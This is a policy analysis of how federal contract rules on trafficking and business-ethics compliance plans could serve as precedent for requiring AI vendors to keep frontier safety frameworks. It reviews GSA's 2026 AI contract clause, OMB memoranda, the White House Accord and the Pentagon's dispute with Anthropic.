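# Federal contractor compliance-plan rules as a precedent for requiring AI safety frameworks

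## How federal contracts require written compliance programs

United States executive agencies buy goods and services under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a shared set of rules that includes standard contract clauses. These clauses become binding once they are in a signed contract. Most cover ordinary matters such as payment, delivery and inspection, but a few require the company to keep a written program for preventing, detecting and correcting a particular kind of misconduct. The two main examples concern human trafficking and business ethics.

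Developers of the most capable AI models also keep written policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks, on how they will prevent serious harm. A procurement rule could require AI vendors to keep one in order to sell to the government. What does experience with the trafficking and ethics clauses show about such a requirement?

### From rulebook to signed contract

The FAR keeps policy and contract language in separate places. National Law Review's *The Government Contractor Code of Business Ethics and Conduct* (2026) explains that the ethics policy is in Subpart 3.10, and a clause in Part 52 turns it into a contractual obligation. A company must do what the clause in its own contract requires.

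A purchase usually starts with a solicitation, the document in which an agency describes what it wants and invites offers. The solicitation includes the clauses that the contract will contain and provisions that apply only to the bidding stage. The trafficking rules use both. The Federal Acquisition Regulation requires agency officials to insert a provision about compliance plans when at least $700,000 of the contract's value may involve performance outside the United States. They leave it out if the whole purchase consists of commercially available off-the-shelf items, meaning ordinary commercial goods that the government buys unmodified.

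After companies submit offers, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.222-56 Certification Regarding Trafficking in Persons Compliance Plan* (2025) requires the "apparent successful offeror" (the company in line to win) to submit a certification before award. This is a signed statement that the company has a compliance plan and has put it into effect. The regulation's *22.1703 Policy* calls for a new certification every year after award. It also requires the prime contractor, which deals directly with the government, to collect certifications from subcontractors whose share of the work meets the same tests. Lawyers call passing duties down in this way "flow-down." The government's leverage comes from the company's desire to win the contract and, after award, from its desire for payment and renewal.

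The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is being rewritten. In 2025 the FAR Council, which issues the regulation, began posting model replacement text. Nearly all agencies adopted it through class deviations, which are authorized departures from the rules for a whole class of contracts. The Department of Commerce (2025), for example, gave its contracting officers revised language for Parts 1 through 53. Formal rulemaking followed. By late September 2026, the Council had started eight of twelve planned rulemakings but had not given a date for final rules, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*.

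The ethics requirement looks likely to survive the FAR overhaul. Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity-Specific Process* says the proposed text retains contractor codes of conduct. Wiley's earlier alert, *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), describes the changes to that part of the FAR as mainly stylistic. It adds that the Council may renumber every clause, so current citations could soon be out of date.

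### Who runs the system

The contracting officer, who has authority to sign, administer and end a contract, receives the company's certifications and decides what to do if the company does not comply. Contracting officers are professional buyers, and their job does not make them experts on labor abuse or AI.

Each large agency also has an Inspector General, an independent office that audits the agency and investigates fraud and misconduct. A separate suspending and debarring official can exclude a company from federal awards temporarily (suspension) or for a fixed term (debarment). Subpart 9.4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation sets the procedures and provides for a list of excluded firms. For a company that depends on federal business, exclusion can cost far more than losing one contract.

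The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress and is not part of this chain. Its auditors examine whether agencies enforce their own requirements. For *Human Trafficking* (2024), they reviewed the files of 12 contracts at four agencies and interviewed officials there.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.222-50 Combating Trafficking in Persons* (2025) requires a contractor to tell the contracting officer and the Inspector General immediately if it receives a credible report of trafficking-related abuse, such as a subcontractor confiscating workers' passports on an overseas project. The contracting officer must then promptly notify the Inspector General, the debarring official and, if appropriate, law enforcement, under the rule reproduced by J. J. Keller Compliance Network. The officer may also order the contractor to take specific steps or to enforce its compliance plan.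 Investigators can ask for documents and for reasonable access to facilities and staff. If the contractor has failed in its duties, the consequences can range from removing an employee from the work to terminating the contract or debarring the company.

### The two precedents

The anti-trafficking clause prohibits forced labor, sex trafficking and practices that can trap people working on government contracts, such as charging them recruitment fees, misleading them about wages or withholding their identity documents. The rule goes back to a 2003 statute. As the Federal Register (2007) recounts, the Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA issued an interim version in April 2006 that applied to service contracts but excluded commercial services. According to the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 22.17*, the prohibitions now apply to all acquisitions, but a compliance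 plan is required only for portions of a contract that are worth more than $700,000 and involve services performed abroad or goods acquired there, other than off-the-shelf items. The plan must suit the size of the contract and the risk of trafficking, and must cover such matters as recruitment, housing and a way for workers to report abuse. The contractor posts the relevant contents at the workplace and on its website. The contracting officer is the first to check compliance and may ask for the plan but, as GAO pointed out, does not have to. Four of the six plans that GAO obtained were missing required contents.

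The ethics clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.203-13 Contractor Code of Business Ethics and Conduct* (2021), protects the government as a customer from fraud, bribery, conflicts of interest, illegal gratuities and violations of the False Claims Act, which imposes triple damages on those who knowingly make false claims for federal money. The clause generally applies to contracts expected to exceed $7.5 million and last more than 120 days. Within 30 days of award, the company must have a written code of conduct and make it available to every employee working on the contract. Within 90 days, it must add a training program and an internal control system, which consists of the procedures, assigned responsibilities, reviews and reporting channels it uses to check its own conduct. Small businesses and sellers of commercial products or services are exempt from the 90-day requirements.

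Under the ethics clause, the company reviews its own compliance. Unlike the trafficking clause, the ethics clause does not require the company to submit an annual certification or give its code to the contracting officer. The company must report credible evidence of the listed offenses to the Inspector General and cooperate with government audits and investigations, so much of the outside scrutiny comes after something has gone wrong. The National Law Review notes that the Justice Department and the federal sentencing guidelines both take into account whether a company had a working compliance program. This gives the company a reason to maintain one even if no official asks to see it.

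Like the trafficking plan, an AI safety framework is meant mostly to protect people who are not parties to the contract. It also resembles the ethics program, because it deals more with how the whole company is run than with the work at one site.

### Requiring a result, a practice or a plan

A buyer that wants to prevent a harm can require a result, a specific practice, or a plan that the company writes itself. The trafficking clause contains all three. The required result is that contractors not use forced labor. The required practice covers workers who must relocate for the job. If the law or the contract calls for a written work document, the employer must provide it at least five days before the worker moves. In the compliance plan, the contractor decides how it will prevent its agents and subcontractors from abusing workers.

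*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) draws the same distinction for regulators, under the names performance-based, technology-based and management-based regulation. It argues that the choice among them depends on what the government can know. Requiring a result works when officials can measure the result at reasonable cost. Requiring a practice works when firms are similar and their technology is stable, because officials can then find one good method and prescribe it to everyone. The case for requiring a plan is strongest where results are hard to measure and firms differ or keep changing, because the other two approaches work poorly there. A firm usually knows its own operations better than any official could, but it has less reason to spend money looking for dangers that fall on other people, so a planning duty forces it to look.

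Meat inspection is one of their examples. Federal inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way of finding microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry processors to write hazard plans. A processor must

- identify what could go wrong at each stage of production;
- pick out the points where it can control the hazard, and set a limit for each;
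- monitor those limits, and correct the process when it breaches one.

The department let firms choose their own limits and methods. Its inspectors do not approve plans in advance, but they may read the plans and records, take their own samples, and cite a firm whose plan is inadequate or whose food is contaminated. Inspectors can therefore at least partly test the result the plan is meant to produce, as well as review the plan itself.

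Other planning rules are much weaker. Under a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, which Coglianese and Lazer also describe, firms had to analyze their chemical use and write plans to reduce it, and a state-authorized planner had to certify each plan. The law did not require firms to follow their plans, and the public could not read them. Requiring a plan therefore leaves open whether the company must carry it out, who can see it, and whether anyone can reject it. Even well-designed planning rules may deliver only modest gains. Coglianese and Nash concluded in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies can produce positive results, but probably not reliably enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

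### What a frontier safety framework contains

A frontier safety framework is a developer's written policy on how it assesses severe risks from its most capable models and what safeguards it applies. A current example is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published on May 28, 2026. It covers risks of severe harm, including a model's materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Its main parts are typical:

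- **Risk thresholds.** OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into tiers. For cyberattacks, a model in the lowest tier offers help comparable to public resources or assists with known methods of attack. One way for a model to reach the highest tier is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention.
- **Evaluations.** Before deployment, models go through tests that approximate whether they have reached a new tier. OpenAI also draws on other evidence, such as experts' attempts to draw out harmful behavior.
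- **Safeguards.** If the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further protections.
- **Governance.** The document allocates responsibility for managing risk and sets a process for approving changes to the framework.

These thresholds can affect real decisions. In August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The threshold came from OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) describes as the foundation of its approach. The newer document applies relevant parts of that framework to legal requirements.

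Other developers organize their frameworks differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has chapters on a safety roadmap, periodic risk reports with external review, and governance. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the research organization METR, counts 12 company policies that deal with accountability but only eight that describe conditions for halting development plans.

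Anthropic (2026) calls its policy a voluntary framework, but that word no longer describes every developer's framework. OpenAI wrote its newer document to meet the baseline requirements of a California law and of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. At least some vendors would therefore already have the document that a federal contract clause would require. The clause could add a duty to the government as a customer, enforced by contract penalties.

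The conditions that favor requiring a plan seem to hold roughly for frontier AI. The potential harms are too severe for a buyer to wait and count them. The available tests are only proxies for those harms, and OpenAI treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model may be able to do. Methods also change quickly. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. A contracting officer who wrote one developer's safeguards into a long contract in 2024 could have been enforcing an outdated method within a year.

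The comparison is weaker in two ways. The trafficking plan covers work done for the government, but an AI developer makes many important safety decisions while training a model and preparing it for all its customers, possibly before any agency orders it. The trafficking plan is also meant to prevent acts that the government has listed, so an official can assess whether it is likely to do so. In a frontier safety framework, the developer usually sets the danger thresholds.

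## What federal AI contracts and the White House Accord require now

As of early December 2026, no government-wide contract clause required AI vendors to keep a frontier safety framework. The closest requirement in force is a clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the contracts that other agencies use to buy commercial technology. The clause mainly covers government data in large language models (LLMs) and has only a few terms on how the models behave. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed in September, more closely resembles a safety program, but it is voluntary.

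### How GSA's clause changed between March and October

GSA's clause is number 552.239-7001 in the agency's supplement to the FAR. The first public version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March and required contracting officers to insert the clause in solicitations and contracts for AI capabilities. GSA planned to introduce it through an update to the Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts with commercial sellers. The law firm Bradley (2026) warned that sellers would have 60 days to accept the change and would probably lose their chance to negotiate if they accepted without studying it first.

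Two terms in that first draft could have made it harder for developers to carry out their safety frameworks. According to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), vendors would have had to grant the government an irrevocable license to use their systems for "any lawful" purpose. The draft also barred a system from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies," although it limited how officials could interpret that rule. Gibson Dunn expected the ban to restrict filters and other guardrails that go beyond what the law requires. Many of the safeguards in a frontier safety framework do so. For example, a developer that blocks help with dangerous but legal research is following its own policy.

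Industry pushed back, and GSA delayed the rollout. On June 17 it published a rewritten draft for comment in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists the main concessions. GSA dropped the "any lawful" license, protected data that contractors already owned, and required written notice and a chance to fix problems before it could terminate a contract for cause. It also dropped a requirement to use only American AI systems. The law firm Wiley's June alert, *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*, describes the replacement as a duty to maximize the use of models from companies incorporated in the United States and subject to its law.

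The June draft covered fewer uses of AI but more contracts. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* explains that the draft applied only where a language model processed government data, and that it excluded models built into common products such as word processors. But the draft extended from the Schedule to every contract that GSA administers. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) pointed out that the draft would also bind developers, operators and integrators that might have no contract with the government.

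GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) warned of a chilling effect on commercial sellers. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower license and asked GSA to phase the clause in, but said the duties on developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were unworkable. The software trade group BSA asked GSA to limit the clause to model developers and to drop its foreign-origin restrictions on open-source components. FedScoop's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) covered critics including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia. ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) proposed replacing uniform duties with a risk-based standard modeled on the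 National Institute of Standards and Technology's Risk Management Framework, which would move toward something like a compliance plan.

GSA posted its final text on September 28. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the changes, several of which address specific complaints.

| Complaint about the June draft | GSA's final text |
|---|---|
| It bound companies because of their role in the supply chain | Duties pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data |
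| Its foreign-control rules could exclude open-source AI | Contractors need not pass those rules down to fully open models or open-source components, but open-weight models get no exemption |
| Its "unbiased AI principles" were unworkable | The list of principles is gone, and vendors must use "reasonable efforts" to make answers factual |
| Its scope was unclear | The clause applies when the government is buying AI, and generally not to a contractor's internal tools |

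Other changes made the final clause stricter than the June draft. It expressly covers document and productivity tools that use AI. The government may also suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had dealt with performance problems.

*‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) found warmer reactions than in August. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology expected the pared-back text to do much less harm, but worried that an official with a political agenda could read the duty to prioritize accuracy and objectivity very broadly. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" because she did not know what the phrase meant, and she wanted requirements that contractors could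 understand. A safety clause would face the same complaint if it required "adequate safeguards against severe risk" without defining those words.

### What the final clause requires

The clause took effect on October 19 as a class deviation, and formal rulemaking is to follow. Such a deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation, according to *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), a memorandum by GSA's senior procurement executive. New solicitations must include the clause. Contracting officers may also add it to an existing contract, but GSA's rules then call for "appropriate consideration," which in contract law means something of value in return. A vendor with a long-running GSA contract may therefore not be bound by the clause yet. GSA planned to add the clause to the Schedule on November 6.

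According to Wiley's October alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause applies when the government is buying a chatbot, an agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature, and when government data goes into or comes out of the model. Otherwise, the clause automatically drops out of the contract.

A covered contractor has these main duties:

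- **Violations.** It must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause.
- **Subcontractors.** It must pass the clause down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model. It must use best efforts to vet and oversee them, and demonstrate compliance with their attestations and with records of its own due diligence.
- **Model changes.** It must tell the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that weakens a model's guardrails, makes it less truthful, worsens its performance or increases bias.
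- **Replacement models.** Before it retires a model, it must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the successor alongside the old one, for at least 30 days if the new version is a major one and 15 if it is minor.
- **Testing.** It must use best efforts to provide the tools the government needs to run its own automated tests on the system as its employees actually use it.

The details of the last three requirements come partly from *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), in which a business blogger recommends the clause as a model for private buyers. The notice of a model change must describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and any negative effects the vendor found. For AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, the vendor must also supply a summary of the intermediate actions the system records. If a required capability does not exist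 when the government awards the contract, the vendor may make its best efforts to build it and offer a stopgap in the meantime. This flexibility is sensible while the technology is still changing, but it makes a breach harder to prove.

When a contract ends, the vendor must permanently delete government data and anything it built from that data, including fine-tuned models, and must document the deletion. If the government terminates a contract for cause, the vendor may have to pay for decommissioning the system. GSA capped that liability at 25 percent of the affected order.

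Like the anti-trafficking rules, the clause flows down to subcontractors, requires prompt reporting and makes contractors monitor their subcontractors. But judging by the descriptions from Wiley, Zava and Will, it has no equivalent of the trafficking clause's compliance plan or annual certification. It relies instead on attestations from subcontractors and the contractor's own records. Part of the reason may be that GSA's acquisition regulation generally forbids the agency to require certifications from contractors unless a federal statute on certifications allows them.

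### Where the clause touches on safety

None of these duties amounts to a safety framework. The accounts by Wiley, Zava and Will mention no duty to write a policy on severe risks, set thresholds for dangerous capabilities or test for those capabilities before releasing a model. The clause does give agencies some influence over safety, because it requires notice when guardrails are weakened and lets agencies test AI systems and suspend their use.

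The notice may be the most useful of the three, because guardrails are among the safeguards that frontier frameworks describe. But Zava points out that the seven days start when the vendor identifies the change, so an agency may learn of it only after its staff have used the altered model. Unlike the planning duties that Coglianese and Lazer describe, the rule does not require the vendor to look for problems, and a vendor that tests less will have less to report. A clause requiring a framework could fix this by also requiring tests.

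The government has the right to test for bias, truthfulness, "safety" and any other factor it chooses. This is a little like meat inspectors' power to take their own samples. But the agency tests a finished product, in the form its employees use, after the developer has decided to release it. An automated test of an agency's chatbot might show whether it refuses harmful requests. It would show much less about what the underlying model could do with its safeguards removed, or about a more powerful model that the developer uses only internally.

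The 72-hour rule has a similar limit. It applies only to violations of the clause, most of which would concern data. If a vendor's model helped a criminal attack a hospital unconnected to the contract, the vendor would not obviously have violated the clause.

Drafters of a safety clause also could not simply reuse GSA's flow-down language, because of its concession on supply chains. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," and GSA largely agreed. This makes sense for a data rule, since a company that never sees government records cannot leak them. A safety framework is different because only the developer can decide how to train a model or whether to release it. If an integrator downloads an open-weight model and runs it for an agency on its own servers, the developer handles no government data. It therefore falls outside the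 final definition of a subcontractor, even though it made most of the decisions that matter for safety.

The clause's precedence rule overrides any conflicting contractor policy or terms of service, including click-through terms. A safety framework is a contractor policy, so the clause prevails wherever the two conflict. Most of the clause's data duties will not conflict with a framework. Still, a new clause that made the framework mandatory would have to specify which document prevails, at least for safeguards against severe harm.

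### White House memoranda and defense law

GSA's clause applies only to GSA contracts. Other agencies follow instructions from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and purchasing. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, covers AI purchasing across the executive branch. Among other things, agencies must prevent vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent and avoid becoming dependent on one supplier. Bradley reads the memorandum as directing all agencies to adopt requirements similar to GSA's.

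A companion memorandum, M-25-21, comes closer to addressing safety. Before an agency uses AI in a "high-impact" way, such as to help decide who receives a benefit, it must test the system and assess its likely effects. It must then monitor the system and maintain appropriate human oversight. These duties fall on the agency, while the vendor supplies information. Because the memorandum covers how agencies use AI, it largely excludes dangerous capabilities that an agency never uses.

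The strongest documentation duties came from a political dispute about bias. A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles." OMB's December 2025 memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, directs agencies to collect at least an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to report problems, and a model, system or data card from vendors. These cards typically describe how a developer trained a model, what risks the developer found and how the model scored on tests.

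Of the documents that federal buyers now routinely request, the system card comes closest to a safety document. Developers often use it to report results from the tests that their frameworks call for. But the card describes a single model at release, while a framework commits the company to rules for future models. An agency that collects only the card can read the test results without knowing what result would have stopped the release. Requesting the framework as well would add little paperwork for a developer that has already published one.

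GSA's final clause keeps part of this arrangement. Will reported that vendors must still provide documentation and testing methods tied to the unbiased AI principles on request, even though GSA removed most of the principles themselves from the text. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, said the executive order leaves GSA limited discretion. She saw the cuts as a sign that the requirement is unworkable, both technically and as a contract term. Still, the episode shows that the White House can order a new kind of AI documentation and have agencies collecting it within months.

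Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 separately directs the Pentagon to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires, and to write that framework into defense contract rules. The framework addresses risks including theft, tampering and weak points in the supply chain. It overlaps with frontier safety frameworks, which usually cover model security too because a thief could remove a model's safeguards. But protecting a model from theft doesn't prevent a company from releasing it to the public with a dangerous capability.

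### The Accord's commitments and deadlines

AI companies signed the Accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026, committing to govern themselves through internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Accord's name can mislead. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, and that an executive order issued the same day as the Accord told agencies to adopt the term without changing the legal definition.

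On December 3 the White House set deadlines for some of the commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Because the deadline for hiring auditors is a month earlier, an auditor may have to agree on the scope of its work before the standards for judging the company are settled.

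In structure, the Accord looks much more like the ethics clause than like GSA's AI clause. The Accord and the ethics clause both call for internal controls and expect the company to make particular people responsible for them. The Accord's first deadline falls 93 days after the signing, close to the ethics clause's 90 days. Unlike the ethics clause, the Accord also brings in an outside auditor.

The Accord lacks the enforcement that comes with a contract. Its commitments are voluntary, and GSA had posted its clause the day before the signing. A company that hired its auditor late would be breaking a promise to the White House, but GSA's clause would give a contracting officer no grounds to withhold payment or end a contract. The Accord by itself also does not bind vendors that have not signed it. A procurement rule could make the same four commitments conditions of sale. The six companies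 would find it hard to call them impractical after agreeing to them in public, but they might not accept them if violations could lead to debarment.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Procurement can also work against a vendor's safety policies, as it did in 2026. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon refused to accept restrictions. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* recounts that the Pentagon reportedly gave the company an ultimatum to allow use for "all lawful purposes," and that all federal agencies were then ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology. Soon afterward, GSA released its March draft, which includes a license for "any lawful" purpose.

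The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer follows the litigation in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

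The restrictions at issue concerned how a customer could use the models, not the capability thresholds in a frontier safety framework. The appeals court's reasoning is more relevant to such frameworks, since the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Many safeguards depend on that ability, because a developer that finds a flaw after release has to be able to change the model or restrict access to it. A federal rule could therefore require a vendor to keep controls that a federal customer treats as a reason not to buy. A clause requiring safety frameworks would need to state which controls a vendor may keep after the government buys access to a model, and whether an agency can waive them.

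## Choosing the legal basis

The federal government could require contractors to keep a safety framework through a statute, an executive order, a FAR rule or a class deviation. These routes are often combined, with Congress or the President ordering a policy and the FAR Council then writing the clause that binds contractors. The choice affects how soon contractors must comply and how easily a later administration can drop the requirement.

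| Route | How it works | Speed | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress creates the duty and usually leaves the clause to the FAR Council | Depends on Congress; the clause then took under six months for ethics and 26 months for trafficking | Congress repeals or amends it |
| Executive order | The President directs agencies to impose the duty | Immediate for agencies, but contractors usually wait for a clause | Any President can revoke it in a day |
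| FAR rule | The Council proposes text, takes comments and issues a final rule | 10 to 17 months from proposal to effect for the trafficking plan and the ethics rules | A later rule removes it |
| Class deviation | An agency departs from the FAR for a whole class of contracts | Days to months | The agency rescinds it, or a rule replaces it |

An executive order also needs legal authority, and presidents usually rely on a 1949 law that lets them set purchasing policy to promote economy and efficiency. In 2021 President Biden used it to require COVID-19 vaccination for many contractors' employees. Three federal appeals courts kept injunctions against the mandate at least partly in place, largely because they doubted that a purchasing law reached so far into public health. An order about how a developer trains models for all its customers could face the same objection. The government could answer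 that its own agencies rely on those models, but that answer is weaker for duties less closely related to the product the agencies buy.

### How the trafficking clause lost a program and gained a plan

The trafficking clause began with a narrow instruction from Congress. The 2003 statute, as amended in 2005, required contracts to let the government terminate them if a contractor or subcontractor engaged in trafficking. The interim rule of April 2006 went further and required contractors to establish policies and procedures, run an awareness program and obtain written agreement from their employees.

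Commenters objected that the statute required none of this, and the two interagency councils that draft FAR changes largely gave way. Their revised interim rule, *Federal Acquisition Regulation; FAR Case 2005-012, Combating Trafficking in Persons* (Federal Register, 2007), took effect on August 17, 2007, replacing the first version of a trafficking compliance program after 16 months. The revised rule required contractors only to notify employees of the government's policy and of the penalties for violating it.

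Returning to the statute's wording also broadened the clause. Congress had made no exceptions, so the councils dropped the 2006 rule's limits and extended the clause to all contracts. They were still defending its application to commercial purchases in the final rule, published in the Federal Register (2009).

The compliance plan came later, after the Commission on Wartime Contracting and agency Inspectors General documented trafficking problems in government contracting. President Obama signed Executive Order 13627 on September 25, 2012. Congress followed on January 2, 2013 with Title XVII of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2013. Both required a compliance plan and annual certifications for contracts performed abroad and worth more than $500,000.

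Contractors did not have to comply until March 2, 2015, more than 29 months after the executive order. The FAR Council held a public meeting in March 2013, published a proposed rule that September, and published the final rule, *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Ending Trafficking in Persons* (2015), in the Federal Register on January 29, 2015. The rule did not automatically apply to older contracts. Contracting officers had to add the clause to existing contracts that allowed repeat orders, and each contractor had to agree to the change.

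The plan's statutory basis made it harder to remove, but also to adjust. One commenter on the 2013 proposal warned that contractors would split subcontracts to stay below $500,000. Others wanted a contract's full value to count even if only part of the work took place abroad. The councils replied that the statute and the order set the thresholds. They had more freedom on other provisions, and dropped a proposed duty to interview employees who might be victims or witnesses.

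Title XVII also did not mention commercial purchases, so the FAR Council had to decide whether it covered them. The Council formally determined that exempting commercial items would not be in the government's interest. The plan's exemption for off-the-shelf goods came from the executive order. An AI statute with the same gap would leave officials to decide whether it applied to commercial services, the form in which AI vendors generally sell access to their models.

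Later amendments have also been slow to reach contracts. A 2022 law requires an agency head to refer a contractor to the debarring official when an Inspector General substantiates a trafficking allegation. The proposed rule to implement it did not appear in the Federal Register until July 2024.

### How the ethics clause grew

The ethics clause began as a recommendation in the Defense Department's supplement to the FAR, which advised contractors to have standards of conduct and internal controls but did not require them. In 2007 the FAR councils proposed making a code of conduct mandatory across the government, without waiting for a statute. Several commenters wanted it to remain voluntary. The councils replied in the Federal Register (2007) that, according to the Army's suspension and debarment official, most of the small businesses he encountered in misconduct cases had no compliance program,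 despite the Defense Department's recommendation.

The final rule took effect on December 24, 2007, ten months after the proposal. It introduced the written code, the training and the internal control system. The councils finished it quickly partly by moving the most contentious material, the proposed duties to disclose violations and cooperate fully with investigators, into a separate rulemaking.

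Congress settled the question of disclosure in June 2008, when the Close the Contractor Fraud Loophole Act became law as part of a supplemental spending bill. The "loophole" was that the councils' pending disclosure proposal exempted commercial items and work performed abroad. According to Cohen Seglias' *Ethics in Federal Government Contracting* (2026), the Act covered contracts worth more than $5 million and lasting more than 120 days.

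The resulting rule, published in the Federal Register (2008) on November 12, took effect a month later. It expanded the requirements for internal controls and added the disclosure duty, which also covers significant overpayments. It let the government suspend or debar a company if one of its principals knowingly failed to make a timely disclosure. The councils could issue the rule so soon after the Act because they had published their proposal seven months before it passed.

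In 2007 the councils assured commenters that officials would not review contractors' plans "unless a problem arises." A rule in the Federal Register (2011) then made government contract administrators responsible for ensuring that contractors had implemented the ethics clause.

The statute seems to support only part of that clause. The FAR's description of its ethics subpart, which Cohen Seglias reproduces, links the subpart to a law on "Notification of Violations of Federal Criminal Law or Overpayments" and lists codes of conduct separately. The disclosure duty therefore has clear statutory backing, but the parts that most resemble an AI safety framework, namely the code, the training and much of the control system, appear to rest on regulation.

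### What the FAR overhaul has kept

The FAR overhaul tests how much that difference matters. President Trump's Executive Order 14275, signed on April 15, 2025, directs that the FAR contain "only provisions required by statute or essential to sound procurement." It gave officials 180 days to amend the regulation. They did not amend it by then, but agencies had begun using model text through class deviations.

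Deviations have already displaced much of the official text. In two memoranda, the Department of Defense (DoD) told its contracting officers to use the rewritten Part 3, which contains the ethics rules, from February 1, 2026, and the rewritten Part 22, which contains the trafficking rules, from February 17.

Both clauses have survived so far. The model text for Part 3 leaves the ethics clause unchanged and states more directly that the disclosure duty applies even to contractors whose contracts lack the clause. Redstone GCI's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Changes Are Out for Public Comments* (2026) reports that the FAR Council limited the proposed permanent version to requirements in statutes and executive orders, and the disclosure law is on its list.

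The code of conduct also survived, even though the disclosure law does not obviously require it. The Council may regard codes as essential to sound procurement, or it may have seen little point in splitting a clause it had to keep in part. Either way, sharing a clause with a statutory duty probably helped the code survive.

The text of the trafficking clause is less settled, although its statutory support is stronger. The model text keeps the trafficking subpart but sets the compliance-plan threshold at $550,000, compared with $700,000 in the official text. GSA's memorandum adopting the new Part 22 lists eliminating non-statutory language and preserving essential government-wide standards among the overhaul's aims. *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* covers two rounds of proposed rules, and neither included Part 22, so as of late September the new version still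 depended on deviations. The Council could rewrite the details, but it cannot abolish the plan requirement while Title XVII remains law.

Even statutory duties could be removed, though that would take a vote in Congress. According to the overhaul's website, OMB and the FAR Council will recommend that Congress change laws that conflict with the project's goals and that the White House rescind requirements based on executive orders.

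A proposed expiry rule would make non-statutory duties even less durable than statutory ones. The law firm Schwabe explains that any FAR section not required by statute would expire four years after taking effect unless the Council renewed it through rulemaking. The expired text would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until another rule removed it. OMB (2026) describes the process as a comprehensive review, with public input, at least every four years. Redstone GCI expects a separate rule to implement it.

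Schwabe's main example is a rule that reserves many purchases for small businesses when at least two of them are likely to compete. A statute requires this for smaller purchases, but above a certain value the FAR Council retained it only as sound procurement policy. That part could lapse if the Council did not renew it. Similarly, the ethics clause's disclosure duty could remain in force while its code requirement lapsed.

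Regular review could suit AI, because a framework clause written in 2027 may be badly out of date by 2031. But the duty would lapse by default, so opponents would only have to block its renewal. Vendors that expected it to lapse might also put off hiring the staff and building the testing capacity that a good framework needs.

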